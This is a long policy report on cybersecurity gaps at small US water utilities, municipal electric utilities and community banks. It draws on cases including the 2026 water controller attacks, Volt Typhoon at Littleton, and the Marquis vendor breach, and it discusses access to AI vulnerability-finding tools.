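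Some controllers also had no password, or still had the factory default, which is often easy to look up. The FBI had seen the attacks on only two models, Rockwell Automation's MicroLogix 1100 and 1400. After connecting, the attackers changed the controller's network address, so the utility's screens could no longer connect to it. They also set a new password, which locked the operators out. If the controller only reported a tank level, the operators lost that reading. If it ran a pump, the pump could stop, and the utility then needed someone who knew how to run it by hand.

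At least one organization found a potentially more serious problem when its staff noticed discrepancies at several sites in the ladder logic, the diagram-like language technicians use to program controllers. An attacker who changes the program can make equipment behave dangerously while the operator's screen looks normal and no alarm sounds. The July advisory had warned about this risk, which is one reason the FBI and EPA asked utilities to compare the program running in each controller with a trusted copy. Nobody has reported that the July attackers used such a change to contaminate water.

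Many small utilities pay an outside contractor to set up their controls. If a contractor uses the same weak setup for every customer, an attacker who learns to break into one can break into the others with little extra work. CISA also warned that contractors and equipment suppliers had installed modems that don't appear in utilities' records, so a town may not know it has a modem to disconnect.

The equipment is also hard to patch. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, told McLaughlin that the manufacturer has to certify a fix before it is installed, and that the plant may have to stop during installation. For some machines no fix exists, because manufacturers stop releasing patches for controllers they no longer support, even though those controllers may keep running pumps for years.

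Better patching might not have helped much in July, however. Katersky's sources said that the attackers had used a vulnerability in widely used utility software, for which a fix was available. But the federal notices describe a simpler attack, and mainly advise utilities to take controllers off the public internet, set strong passwords and allow connections only from known computers. If the notices are right, a tool that finds unknown flaws in code would not have addressed the main problem in Braham, which was that a stranger could reach the controls. AI tools might help find exposed controls too, but somebody would still have to go to the site and rearrange the equipment.

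Some operators avoid the risk by staying offline. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which supplies about 135,000 people, keeps its water controls off the internet, and its utilities director told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he had refused repeated advice to connect them. The city was largely unaffected by the recent attacks. Staying offline is expensive for a small town because remote access partly substitutes for staff. An operator who can see every pump on a phone doesn't have to drive to each one. Braham has had to give up remote access and has only two people to visit the pumps.

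### What small systems have to work with

About 91% of community water systems in the United States, or roughly 45,000, serve fewer than 10,000 people each. *Cybersecurity on Tap*, Regal's article for the Aspen Institute, gives a higher share for public water systems, with more than 97% serving small or rural populations. But its total of more than 145,000 systems is about three times the number of community systems because it includes places such as schools and campgrounds that have their own wells.

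National figures on security staff and budgets at systems of this size are scarce, but two towns show how small the staffs can be. Braham has two public works employees, neither of them a security specialist, and Cavendish, Vermont, also has two people to run its water and wastewater. One of them, Chris Hughes, told NPR that it was scary to be "the only door" between the Iranians and the town's water. Matt Holmes, who heads the National Rural Water Association, said in June 2025 that 52% of the full-time operators in a survey planned to retire within ten years.

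Small towns also have few customers to share a fixed cost. If a security specialist cost $100,000 a year in salary and benefits, Plymouth would have to raise $1.25 a year from each resident to hire one, but Braham would have to raise $59, or $236 from a family of four. George said that another employee or new security technology would strain the town's budget, which depends heavily on state aid that has stayed flat while costs have risen. Lee, the head of Dragos, imagined a national leader asking people to accept 15 cents more on their water bills. If Braham sends out 700 bills a month, a guess based on its population, the increase would raise about $1,260 a year. An increase that small could pay for serious protection only if a state or the federal government pooled the money from many places.

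The EPA said in 2024 that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected were violating Section 1433 of the Safe Drinking Water Act. The section requires community systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their computers, and to write an emergency plan. A system can violate it by leaving out part of the risk assessment, so the figure is sometimes overstated, as when Carlson reports it as the share of systems without basic emergency plans for cyberattacks. The figure shows that many utilities had not done the required planning, but it is weak evidence of how many had a controller on the open internet. It also leaves out towns as small as Braham, which are exempt from the requirement. Braham did have a vulnerability assessment, which it was reviewing after the attack. Stahl said that the town "thought all of our bases were covered".

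The share of American water systems that pay attention to cybersecurity is probably higher than another common statistic suggests. Joshua Corman, a public safety expert at the Institute for Security and Technology, concluded that less than half a percent were "paying attention to cybersecurity" because only about 420 utilities belong to WaterISAC. He divided by all of the roughly 151,000 public systems, but 420 is about 0.8% of the 50,000 community systems. Utilities can also pay attention without joining, because the EPA offers free assessments and training to any system and CISA publishes its warnings for everyone. Still, an operator outside WaterISAC was less likely to hear of the attacks in time to disconnect anything, since the organization quickly convened a call for its members.

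Small systems could have prevented the July attacks without closing most of this gap. The EPA said in April that improvements often required changes in procedure rather than expensive equipment, and a new password costs nothing. But many towns have no one whose job includes reading the warning and acting on it. Chris Harris, who heads the Arkansas Rural Water Association, urged his members after the attacks to take exposed devices offline, but he wasn't sure how many had. In his experience, people in a town of 300 wonder why Iran would be interested in them.

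### Local rates and the requirement the EPA withdrew

Regal traces the shortage of money to local politics. In most towns elected officials set the water rates, and a higher bill annoys voters immediately, while a working firewall has no effect they can see. Many small systems also have old pipes to replace. If voters will accept only a limited rate increase, an official may reasonably spend the money on pipes.

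A national requirement could have changed that calculation, and the EPA tried to introduce one. In March 2023, the Biden administration's EPA issued a memorandum telling states to include cybersecurity in sanitary surveys, the periodic inspections they already carry out at public water systems. Inspectors would look for weaknesses that hackers could exploit, and the utility would then need a plan to correct them. Towns could apply for federal grants towards the cost. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, as did water industry groups including the AWWA. A federal appeals court put the requirement on hold, and the EPA withdrew it in October 2023. Volz (2026) recalled in *Hacks on U.S. Water Supply Follow Years of Warnings and Neglect* that the Aliquippa attack became public little more than a month later.

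The opponents argued that Congress had not authorized the EPA to impose the requirement, that the agency had denied the public a chance to comment by issuing a memorandum instead of a regulation, and that small towns couldn't afford to comply. Kevin Morley, who manages federal relations for the AWWA, still describes the requirement as somewhat "one-size-fits-all" and says the EPA did not really involve the people who would have to carry it out. In August, George, a Republican running for state auditor, made a related complaint that states order towns to upgrade their utilities without paying for the upgrades.

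Supporters thought the requirement modest and overdue. Gus Serino, a security consultant and former engineer at the Massachusetts Water Resources Authority, said that defeating it "set us back". He thought the fixes took little effort or money and would have removed most of the easy targets, though not all the risk. The utilities that attackers hit in July included one in western Arkansas, and Arkansas was one of the states that had sued. Supporters can also point to the security rules that the federal government imposed on pipeline companies after a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline in 2021. The companies objected to the first version and got a more flexible one, which the Trump administration has kept despite its general campaign against regulation.

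It is hard to say whether the requirement would have protected Braham. States survey most community systems at least every three years, so by July 2026 an inspector would probably have visited the plant and asked about its computers. The right question would have been whether anyone could reach the controls from the internet. But the inspector could have missed a modem that the town itself had no record of, or the town could have written a plan to fix the problem without carrying it out. The EPA's 70% figure suggests that utilities often fail to meet their existing legal duties. Opponents could cite this as proof that orders are useless without money, and supporters as proof that inspections are needed.

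At least three states (Indiana, Maryland and New York) have recently passed laws requiring water systems to assess their cybersecurity risks, and in August officials knew of no attacks in those states connected with the campaign. This is only weak evidence that the laws helped, because if the attackers had struck 12 of the 50 states at random, the chance of all three escaping would have been about 43%.

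The July attacks have moved the two sides closer. "We need minimum requirements," Morley told The Washington Post in August. His association now supports a bill by Rick Crawford, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, that would have an independent body write the rules under EPA oversight. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, has proposed giving the EPA explicit authority to regulate the sector's cybersecurity directly, which would answer the legal objection from 2023. Later in August, Jones (2026) reported in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water* that support was growing for both stricter oversight and more money, which the AWWA had also asked Congress to provide.

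The Trump administration has cut cybersecurity staff at the Department of Homeland Security and has not sought to renew a cybersecurity grant programme for states. David Hinchman of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told a House hearing in May that the administration intended to leave more infrastructure protection to state and local governments but had not explained how, according to E&E News' *AI-fueled cyberattacks threaten water sector, experts say*.

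## Power: a small Massachusetts utility and the Volt Typhoon intrusion

Unlike water systems, the companies that run America's high-voltage grid must follow federal cybersecurity rules. But the rules leave out much of the local network that carries electricity to homes, including the part that Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments runs in Massachusetts. Chinese hackers spent most of 2023 inside Littleton's computers. It was their group's first known attack on a US electric utility, according to RTO Insider's *Dragos Outlines Voltzite Electric Utility Breach* (2025).

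### A utility with 7,600 meters

Littleton is about 30 miles northwest of Boston and has sold electricity since 1912. It also supplies neighbouring Boxborough, and the two towns together have about 15,000 people. In its 2024 return to the state, the town reported 7,600 electricity meters and $31.7 million in operating revenue. A five-member light board oversees the utility, and Nick Lawler manages it. The utility buys its power from others and owns no transmission lines.

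Littleton can afford security more easily than Braham, the Minnesota town whose water plant hackers shut down in July 2026. A specialist paid $100,000 a year would cost the utility less than $7 per resident, compared with $59 in Braham. But Littleton relied on an outside contractor to maintain its firewall. *Hunting Active Threats in Littleton's Grid*, a 2025 case study by the security firm Dragos, lists the utility's other weaknesses. It lacked specialists in protecting operational technology (OT) and couldn't see much of what was happening on its OT network. It received more security advisories than it could handle, and its office and control traffic shared one network. Dragos doesn't say how many people worked on security.

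### The FBI's call

Lawler got a call from the FBI on the Friday before Thanksgiving in November 2023. The agent said hackers had broken into the utility, then asked for Lawler's personal email address so he could send a link. Lawler thought it was a scam, swore at the agent and hung up, he told Lyons, who interviewed him for The Register in March 2025. He then called the FBI's Boston office, and the same agent answered. (The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months* reports that the assistant general manager took the call.) Federal officials arrived the following Monday with a document about a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon.

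Littleton already had Dragos sensors on its OT network, which it had obtained through an agreement between the Energy Department and the American Public Power Association, the trade body for municipal utilities. Lyons says the sensors were installed in August. But the utility seems to have known nothing about the intruders until the FBI called. Dragos then rushed to deploy the rest of its system, and the sensors helped confirm where the hackers had been.

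In February 2023, the hackers got in through a FortiGate 300D firewall with a known flaw. Its maker, Fortinet, had released a patch in December 2022, but the contractor still hadn't installed it in August. Installing it within a month of its release would probably have kept the hackers out. Littleton later fired the contractor.

Once inside, the hackers stole login credentials and posed as a legitimate employee. They installed no malware, according to CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing*. Dragos saw them moving between machines with ordinary Windows tools for sharing files and operating another computer remotely. Security researchers call this "living off the land", and it is hard to spot because antivirus software mostly looks for malicious files. Littleton's network was also "flat", so anyone with an administrator's login could reach all of it.

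### How long they stayed and what they sought

Dragos gave the best-known figure, "more than 300 days", in comments to SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*. The case study gives no duration. Even if the hackers arrived on 1 February, they had been inside for only 289 days when the FBI called on 17 November. The figure is accurate if they arrived in the first three weeks of February and Dragos counted until they left, about a week before Christmas. The Record's "10 months" is safer. The US government deliberately let them stay for roughly the last month.

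Dragos told SecurityWeek that the hackers wanted the utility's OT operating procedures and data on the physical layout of the grid, which would help them choose where to strike later. It is less clear how much they got. The Record reports evidence that they took data, and Dragos says the compromised information included no sensitive customer data. Lawler acknowledged that the hackers got into the servers but didn't think they had compromised anything related to the substation or engineering.

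Accounts also conflict on whether the hackers reached the equipment that controls the power. In *Patrick Miller Testimony*, Miller (2025) told a US government commission that they had infiltrated the OT systems without disrupting operations. MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of a trade article, credits the utility's network segmentation with keeping them out. That is hard to reconcile with a flat network on which office and control traffic mixed. The case study more cautiously places the hackers' activity "close to the utility's OT". They may well have been able to go further, but nobody has published evidence that they controlled any equipment.

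### Getting them out

Federal investigators installed sensors on the network and asked Lawler to leave the firewall unpatched so they could watch the hackers. He agreed, but it made him more uneasy than anything before it. If the hackers had done damage during those weeks, the utility would have knowingly left them a way in.

After the hackers had gone, the utility rebuilt its whole network in case they had left a hidden way back in, and isolated the key parts from each other. Experts from CISA helped for free. Lawler told the American Public Power Association that a utility as small as his didn't have the staff to do the job alone. In August 2024 government testers spent three weeks trying to break in, without success.

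Littleton has not published the total cost of its recovery, and much of the work was free to the utility. The recovery depended on federal experts, a specialist company and subsidized sensors. Providing all that to hundreds of utilities at once would be hard, especially now that the administration has cut federal cybersecurity staff.

### Why a state would want to be in Littleton

Microsoft first publicly described Volt Typhoon in May 2023. It said the state-sponsored group, based in China, had been active since mid-2021 and had targeted infrastructure in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. Microsoft had moderate confidence that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Volt Typhoon might be preparing for disruptive attacks on infrastructure. The Australian Cyber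 Security Centre republished their advisory as *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. China denies involvement. Dragos uses the name Voltzite for a group that overlaps with Volt Typhoon.

Tim Haugh, who headed the National Security Agency from 2024 until President Trump fired him in 2025, told CBS News that access to a utility like Littleton's had no economic or intelligence value. He thought China could use it only in a crisis or conflict. If the United States were in a confrontation in the Indo-Pacific, failures of basic services at home would draw attention and resources away from it. Blackouts in many towns at once might do that, though a blackout in Littleton alone hardly would.

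The FBI told Lawler that Littleton was one of about 200 victims. The American Public Power Association first described the 200 as critical infrastructure entities across the campaign, but its article on an award to Littleton puts them all in New England. If the second description is right, the national total is probably much higher. US officials have said any number they give is likely too low.

Some small providers would be useful to an enemy on their own. Rural electric cooperatives help power more than 150 military sites, but Littleton is not a major supplier to any base. Fortune (2024) reported that Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, described the group's targets in general as strategic and "not a spray and pray". Lawler gave a simpler explanation for Littleton: "we had a hole and they found it." Both could be right if the hackers chose the electricity sector deliberately and then entered whichever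 utilities had a vulnerable firewall.

Volt Typhoon's patience makes it harder to notice than the attackers who stopped water pumps in July 2026. Officials suspect those attackers were Iranian. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant at around the same time. The wider British power supply was unaffected.

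### Many small providers, few binding rules

Community-owned utilities power about 2,000 American towns and cities and serve more than 55 million people, according to *Testimony of Adrienne Lotto* (Lotto, 2026). Hundreds of these utilities have fewer than 2,000 customers each. Nearly 900 customer-owned cooperatives serve another 42 million people, according to *Testimony of Dr. Nathaniel J. Melby* (Melby, 2026), given at the same House hearing. Both groups include some large organizations.

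Neither witness gave Congress a figure for security staff or budgets. Lotto said that public power utilities employ 100,000 people, including line workers and billing clerks, an average of about 50 per town. The average at the smallest utilities must be much lower. Cooperatives have no shareholders, so their members pay for security through their bills. One in four households served by cooperatives has an income below $35,000.

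Congress created the mandatory rules in 2005. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation drafts security standards with the industry, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them or sends them back. Auditors check compliance, and violations can lead to large fines. But the law covers only the "bulk power system", roughly the large power plants and high-voltage lines, and excludes facilities used for local distribution. Within the bulk system, the rules are less strict for smaller sites than for those whose failure would do the most damage.

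The reasoning is that a fault on a major transmission line can spread across several states, while one at a local utility usually cuts power to only one town. Lawler made the same point when he said that taking out Littleton would have little impact. Volt Typhoon exposes a weakness in this approach, because a regulator who considers each utility separately will rate them all as minor, even if one attacker has access to 200 of them.

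The industry is now arguing about whether small utilities should have to report more of their incidents. Utilities already have to tell the Energy Department about cyber events that could interrupt the grid. A 2022 law will also require operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Lotto objected to applying this to utilities with fewer than 2,000 customers, which she said "pose a negligible risk" to the wider grid. But reports from small victims could help the government find others in the same campaign, much as the FBI found Littleton. A reporting rule would not have helped Littleton itself, because the utility didn't know about the intrusion.

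Much of the sector's other protection is voluntary. Companies that share information about threats get some legal protection under a 2015 law, which Congress let lapse in September 2025 and then revived temporarily. It was due to expire again in December 2026, and electric utilities had joined other industries in asking Congress to renew it (Geller, 2026, *Electric utilities join industries urging renewal of cybersecurity information-sharing law*). About 200 organizations also belong to a programme whose members help each other restore computers after an attack. Together they serve more than 85% of American electricity customers, but most of the country's small utilities are not members.

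### The Energy Department's grants

The main federal help for small providers is the Rural and Municipal Utility Advanced Cybersecurity Grant and Technical Assistance Program. Congress gave it $250 million over five years in 2021. An even split among the roughly 2,900 municipal utilities and cooperatives would come to about $17,000 a year each. The Department of Energy has mostly made larger awards to fewer recipients or worked through trade associations. It gave $4 million each to the associations that represent municipal utilities and cooperatives.

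Grants can pay for things that AI credits can't. Dairyland Power Cooperative in Wisconsin, where Melby is chief information officer, won $3.5 million to improve security with 20 of the local cooperatives it supplies, or about $175,000 for each. Melby expected such awards to let cooperatives hire security professionals as well as buy technology. The American Public Power Association has given more than $14 million to 32 utilities through its government-funded cybersecurity programmes, the kind of help that put sensors in Littleton. Those awards averaged about $440,000 per utility but reached fewer than 2% of the towns with public power.

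The money has gone out slowly. In January 2026 Melby told Congress that about $160 million of the $250 million remained, with less than a year left in the programme's authorization. The department had announced $80 million in awards to support more than 400 cooperatives, but had yet to release much of it, including Dairyland's share. Small cooperatives struggled with the applications and had to compete even for technical advice. The American Public Power Association reported that by February the department had begun notifying municipal utilities of new funding.

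Congress had authorized the programme only through fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, according to *Kentucky Co-op Leader to Congress* from NRECA, the cooperatives' trade association. A House committee unanimously backed a renewal in March, as CyberScoop's *Congress looks to revive critical cyber program for rural electric utilities* reported, and the full House passed it on 29 June. The bill would authorize another $250 million over five years, according to the Office of Congresswoman Mariannette Miller-Meeks' *House Passes Miller-Meeks Bill to Strengthen Cybersecurity for Rural and Municipal Utilities* (2026). The Senate does not appear to have passed it by early December. Even if the Senate passes the bill, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

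### Whether OpenAI's offer reaches them

OpenAI's $1 billion is four times the size of the federal programme, and the company wants recipients to use it in six months instead of five years. A cooperative with a small office staff should also find OpenAI's short web form easier than a competitive federal application. A small utility still waiting for its grant might reasonably try OpenAI first.

The best evidence of OpenAI's contact with the sector is the utility gathering it held in the week of the pledge, whose participants together serve more than half of the US population. The country's municipal utilities and cooperatives supply electricity to less than 30%, so they could not account for that total even if all of them had attended. Some participants may have run water systems instead, so the number of small electricity providers is even harder to estimate. OpenAI presents the gatherings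 as a way to learn from utilities and help them use its tools, but the figure measures only attendance, and a utility that attended may never have used Daybreak.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promoted Daybreak to leaders from the large utilities Duke Energy, Exelon, Southern Company and NextEra at an industry gathering in Colorado Springs, according to a POLITICO report summarized in Investing.com's *OpenAI meets with utility leaders on grid risks from rogue AI*. The White House had encouraged such conversations, S&P Global reported in July. Investing.com adds that state regulators often limit how much technology spending these companies can recover from customers, which may slow their use of AI. Local boards generally set rates at municipal utilities and cooperatives, so the obstacle there is more likely to be what customers can pay.

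Littleton would find it easier to join Daybreak than a cooperative of the same size would. As part of a town government, it should qualify for OpenAI's half-price offer to public bodies, and it could be eligible for the training pilot with MS-ISAC, which is for public-sector and water-system defenders. Cooperatives are private businesses, so they can't use the half-price offer and appear to fall outside the pilot. They would have to rely on credits, and OpenAI has not said what human help would come with them.

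A larger cooperative such as Dairyland might do the work for its smaller members. Dairyland has technical staff and already plans to improve security across their shared systems. Under OpenAI's rules, it would need each local cooperative's permission before examining that cooperative's systems, and it could not lend its access to others. This arrangement still seems more practical than asking 20 small cooperatives to learn the tools separately.

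Michael Coe, who oversees security work at the American Public Power Association, told S&P Global in July that patches and other responses would have to speed up to match what the new models can do. The patch Littleton needed had been available for about two months when the hackers arrived. An AI model with access to the firewall's records might have detected that the patch was missing, but somebody would still have had to install it.

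OpenAI has offered Daybreak to Ukraine to help protect its power grid, but it has not named any small American electricity provider that uses it. No municipal utility or rural cooperative seems to have announced that it uses Daybreak, either. Some may be using it without saying so, since utilities rarely discuss their security. Littleton was the only utility willing to talk to CBS News about a Chinese hack.

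## Banking: community banks, their software vendors and early access to AI

A community bank usually doesn't run its own main software. An outside company called a core processor keeps the record of every account and handles deposits, loans and payments. Other vendors supply the website, the phone app and the marketing tools. Because the bank can't read or patch their code, a tool for finding and fixing flaws in code is less useful to it than the size of its security budget might suggest. But unlike most water systems, the bank has federal examiners who regularly check its computer security.

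### Size and supervision

Regulators define community banks differently. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, counts those with up to $30 billion in assets as community banks, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). Of the 961 banks it supervised in September 2025, 695 had less than $1 billion in assets and only 54 had more than $10 billion. Many other small banks have state charters and different federal regulators. The country has roughly 4,000 community banks, or about one for every twelve community water systems.

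The OCC examines each of its banks every 12 to 18 months and reviews its cybersecurity each time. Examiners rate the bank's technology and can require the bank to correct weaknesses. A bank must also have an information security programme, and must tell its regulator within 36 hours of determining that it has had a serious computer incident. Braham's water department, by contrast, doesn't have to write an emergency plan.

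Bank supervision has been getting lighter, however. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, complained in a June letter that the Federal Reserve was cutting its supervision staff by 30% (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She also objected to a rule, proposed by two other regulators, that would let examiners act on a cyber weakness only if it was "likely" to do the bank material financial harm. She argued that it is hard to call a flaw "likely" to cause harm before a hacker has used it. In September regulators also made more small banks, up to 188 by their estimate, eligible for the longer, 18-month examination cycle (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*).

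An examiner who visits every 18 months can't find each new software flaw, so the visit is more useful for checking whether the bank installs patches promptly and knows which vendors hold its data.

National figures on security staff and spending at community banks are scarce, so it is hard to say how many have a security specialist. There is better evidence that bankers are worried, since more than 400 recently rehearsed their response to a cyberattack in an exercise with CISA. Warren's letter cites a finding that financial firms had more data breaches in 2025 than any other industry, for the second year running. Banks' strict reporting duties may partly explain this.

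### The Marquis breach

Marquis Software Solutions, in Plano, Texas, sells marketing and communications software to hundreds of banks and credit unions. On 14 August 2025, hackers got into its network through a SonicWall firewall and copied files. They took names, addresses, dates of birth, Social Security numbers and account information, but not access codes, according to CU Times' *Breach Affected More Than 670,000, Marquis Software Solutions Reports* (2026).

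The banks had already sent the data to Marquis, so the hackers got it without entering the banks' own systems. In The Record's *Bank software vendor Marquis says more than 670,000 impacted by August breach*, an employee of one affected bank said staff use the platform to see what accounts a customer has and decide what else to sell them. According to the employee, banks typically enter Social Security numbers and account balances, and they record what staff have discussed with each customer.

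At least 74 institutions were affected, according to a November warning from Marquis reported by The Record. Maine officials published a shorter list of 67 (47 credit unions and 20 banks). Even 74 is probably too low, because the employee's bank had sent its customers breach notices but was not among the 74.

Marquis reported 672,075 people affected in its filing in the Maine Attorney General's Office's *Data Breach Notifications*. Law firms and researchers who added up notices from several states had estimated between 788,000 and 1.35 million, and SecurityWeek's *Marquis Data Breach Affects 672,000 Individuals* mentions an earlier estimate of more than 1.6 million. Adding up notices can count a customer twice if both Marquis and a bank reported them. But Marquis's figure may leave out customers of banks that filed their own notices, so it is best treated as a minimum.

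The Illinois credit union 1st MidAmerica has about 63,000 members but reported that the breach may have affected 131,070 people. Marquis presumably still held records on many former members.

Marquis didn't tell the institutions until 27 October and 25 November, 74 and 103 days after it discovered the breach. Letters to customers went out on 2 December. Until Marquis told them, the banks couldn't warn their customers or watch accounts more closely for fraud. Federal rules require a vendor to alert its client banks as soon as possible, but only if an incident disrupts the services it provides, or is likely to, for four hours or more. The theft of files may not trigger the rule if those services keep running.

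The original flaw may have been at SonicWall, one of Marquis's own vendors. Marquis sued SonicWall in February 2026, alleging that hackers had stolen firewall settings and login credentials from SonicWall's cloud backup service. According to the suit, a change SonicWall made to its code in February 2025 created the vulnerability. Marquis also says that SonicWall first estimated that 5% of its customers were affected and assured Marquis that it wasn't one of them. SonicWall did not respond to CU Times' requests for comment.

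If Marquis is right, no bank could have prevented the theft by patching its own systems, and an AI model searching a bank's network would have found nothing wrong. A bank could still have protected itself by sending Marquis less data, since a marketing tool has no obvious need for Social Security numbers, and by insisting on a contract that required quick notice of any theft.

The institutions still faced some of the legal consequences. By the end of January, individuals had sued at least 13 credit unions along with Marquis. A credit union in New Orleans was suing Marquis, partly over the delay.

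### Core processors

A bank can't do much without its core processor. Revell (2026) points out in *It's time for community banks to break free of 'core' limitations* that community banks have long relied on a handful of these companies. A flaw in one company's product can therefore expose many banks at once, though a single patch can also protect them all.

Shortly before OpenAI made its pledge, a group called ShinyHunters stole data from Jack Henry, one of the core processors. Jack Henry refused to pay the hackers and said the breach affected fewer than ten of its client institutions (Pape, 2026, *Jack Henry refuses to pay extortionists after data theft*). A months-long outage at TruStage, a vendor that says it serves 93% of American credit unions, had led to 14 lawsuits by 12 August (Pape, 2026, *CU vendor TruStage faces 14 suits over monthslong outage*). Some of TruStage's clients may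 not have lost any service, but few industries have a supplier with that reach.

The OCC and two other federal agencies examine the most important of these vendors directly, usually together. They choose vendors by how critical their services are and how many banks and how much money depend on them. The agencies then make their reports available to the client banks, whereas a town water department has no such report on the contractor who installed the modem at its pump.

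Reading about a weakness doesn't give a small bank the power to fix it, though. A bank with $300 million in assets is a minor customer to its core processor, and moving every account to a competitor is a large job. *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) reports that community bank executives want regulators to set standards covering the risks from their vendors' use of AI, and these constraints help explain why. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank, thought the industry should be concentrating on core processors and other software suppliers. He said conversations with them had "barely started" in *'Knock on wood'*, a spring 2026 American Banker article about banks' responses to a new AI model.

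### Who got Claude Mythos first

The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. It could find unknown flaws in software and work out how to exploit them with little human help. Anthropic withheld it from the public but gave 12 companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure important software before criminals had anything similar.

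JPMorganChase was the only bank on the list. Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were reportedly examining the model too, and Morgan Stanley's chief executive confirmed that his bank was working with it. In early April the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair called an urgent meeting to warn the largest banks about the risks, according to ProSight's *A Call to Action With Mythos in View*.

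Community bankers worried they would face the same attackers without having seen the tool. Some told ProSight they would rely on trade groups and the big banks as "canaries in the coal mine". Bijan Sanii, who runs the engineering firm Inetco, said hundreds of fairly significant financial institutions were not well protected and had no way to "inoculate themselves".

Anthropic had a reasonable case for limiting early access to a small group. Each additional user makes a dangerous model harder to keep from criminals, and the first partners' fixes to widely used software also protect small banks. Early access would have been less useful to a community bank than to JPMorganChase, which has its own developers and a lot of its own code, because a bank that rents nearly all its software would have had little to scan.

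The small banks mainly lacked information about their vendors. They needed to know whether their core processor had searched its own code with a comparable model, what it had found and when the patches would arrive. Sumeet Chabria, a banking consultant, suggested that banks outside Glasswing make sure their vendors were set up to send early warnings as well as patches. He also said that a vendor unable to show it was checking its code with frontier AI was "an active liability". It is unclear whether any core processor had access to Mythos in April.

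Hildebrand was more optimistic about small banks. Bankwell couldn't match JPMorganChase's spending, he said, but it could make decisions faster, and a model that finds flaws in three hours "rewards a bank that can also act in three hours". Large banks do seem slow. Alexandra Mousavizadeh, who runs the research firm Evident, said some had told her the necessary updates would take a year. But a small bank can act quickly only on the systems it controls, and has to wait for its vendor to fix the rest.

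Mythos soon lost its lead. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on tasks that require finding and exploiting a planted flaw. Mythos solved 68.6% of the hardest tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a few weeks later, solved 71.4%. On 28 May Anthropic said it would release models of the same class as Mythos to its customers within weeks. By then the debate had shifted from Mythos to whether small banks would be the last to get every new model.

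### The community bankers' campaign

The Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), the main trade group for small banks, responded within days of the Mythos announcement. On 15 April, ICBA (2026) reported that it had set up an AI task force of nearly 100 bankers from 39 states and raised members' concerns with Glasswing companies, the Treasury and the White House.

A month later it joined nine other trade associations, from health care to chemical distribution, in a letter to the administration. ICBA's *Leading American Trade Associations Urge Federal Action to Address AI-Enabled Cyber Risk* (2026) summarizes their seven requests. They wanted help adopting AI for defence, better sharing of threat information, more investment in the public catalogue of known software flaws and a larger trained workforce. They also wanted fewer overlapping incident-reporting rules, practical guidance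 on AI risks, and joint testing of advanced models by government, industry and AI companies. None of the requests was for small banks to get new models at the same time as large ones, possibly because such a broad coalition found it easier to agree on general measures.

ICBA got explicit recognition for its members in President Trump's executive order of 2 June. Its president, Rebeca Romero Rainey, said the order adopted parts of the "joint AI action plan", which was probably the May letter or a document based on it. American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models* quotes her as listing a clearinghouse for software flaws among the plan's proposals, and the order created one. As a lobbying group, ICBA has an interest in claiming credit, but the order matches its requests closely enough to suggest that the campaign had some influence.

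That article's headline was premature, because the order told agencies to help with access but did not give any bank a model. The American Bankers Association, which also represents large banks, was more careful. Its president, Rob Nichols, said success would depend on whether "organizations of all sizes" got timely warnings and effective tools (ABA Banking Journal, *Trump signs order to strengthen cybersecurity from AI-enabled threats*, 2026). Nine days after the order, ICBA (2026) was still telling the Senate that it hoped for fair access.

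ICBA published its own advice without waiting for the agencies. ICBA (2026) released a readiness guide on 3 June that its task force had written for other community bankers. Most of the advice concerns vendors, because community banks "can't solve this by looking only inside their own walls", as Dortch (2026), in *Community Bank AI Security Readiness Guide*, puts it. The guide recommends that a bank start with its core processor, its online banking provider and its main financial technology partners, and ask each of them three things:

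- whether AI features are already active in the bank's systems
- whether the vendor will tell the bank before it turns on more
- how the vendor is responding to the hacking abilities of the newest models

The guide also covers contract language, cyber insurance and "fourth-party risk", the danger from a vendor's own suppliers. Marquis says this happened with its supplier SonicWall. Banks should also plan for several incidents at once, such as a vendor outage during an attack on a branch. A bank can do all this without an AI model, but it works only if vendors answer the questions honestly and fix what they find.

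The most concrete offer of access came on 23 October, when ICBA and OpenAI announced an alliance. According to Bacudo (2026), in *OpenAI & ICBA ally to boost community bank cyber defences*, eligible member banks can "explore" subsidized use of Daybreak, subject to OpenAI's requirements, and OpenAI's experts will train ICBA members. Bankers can also exchange information in ICBA's online network, which has more than 8,000 members. For a bank that has never used such a tool, the training may be more useful than the subsidy.

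The alliance started late, 50 days after the pledge, which left a little over four months to meet the programme's six-month target. By early December, neither organization appeared to have published how many banks had applied, gained access or used any credits.

A bank that gets into Daybreak Blue can use GPT-5.5, which is about as capable as Mythos, the model its large competitors had in April. GPT-5.5 slightly outscored Mythos on the British test. But Daybreak Blue still blocks most of the offensive work that such a test involves, and the large banks have presumably moved on to newer models.

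### Whether cheap attacks favour the attacker

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, examined what these models mean for the financial system in July. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *A Mythos moment?*, argue that AI helps both sides but that the costs may favour attackers. (The views are the authors' own and not necessarily the bank's.)

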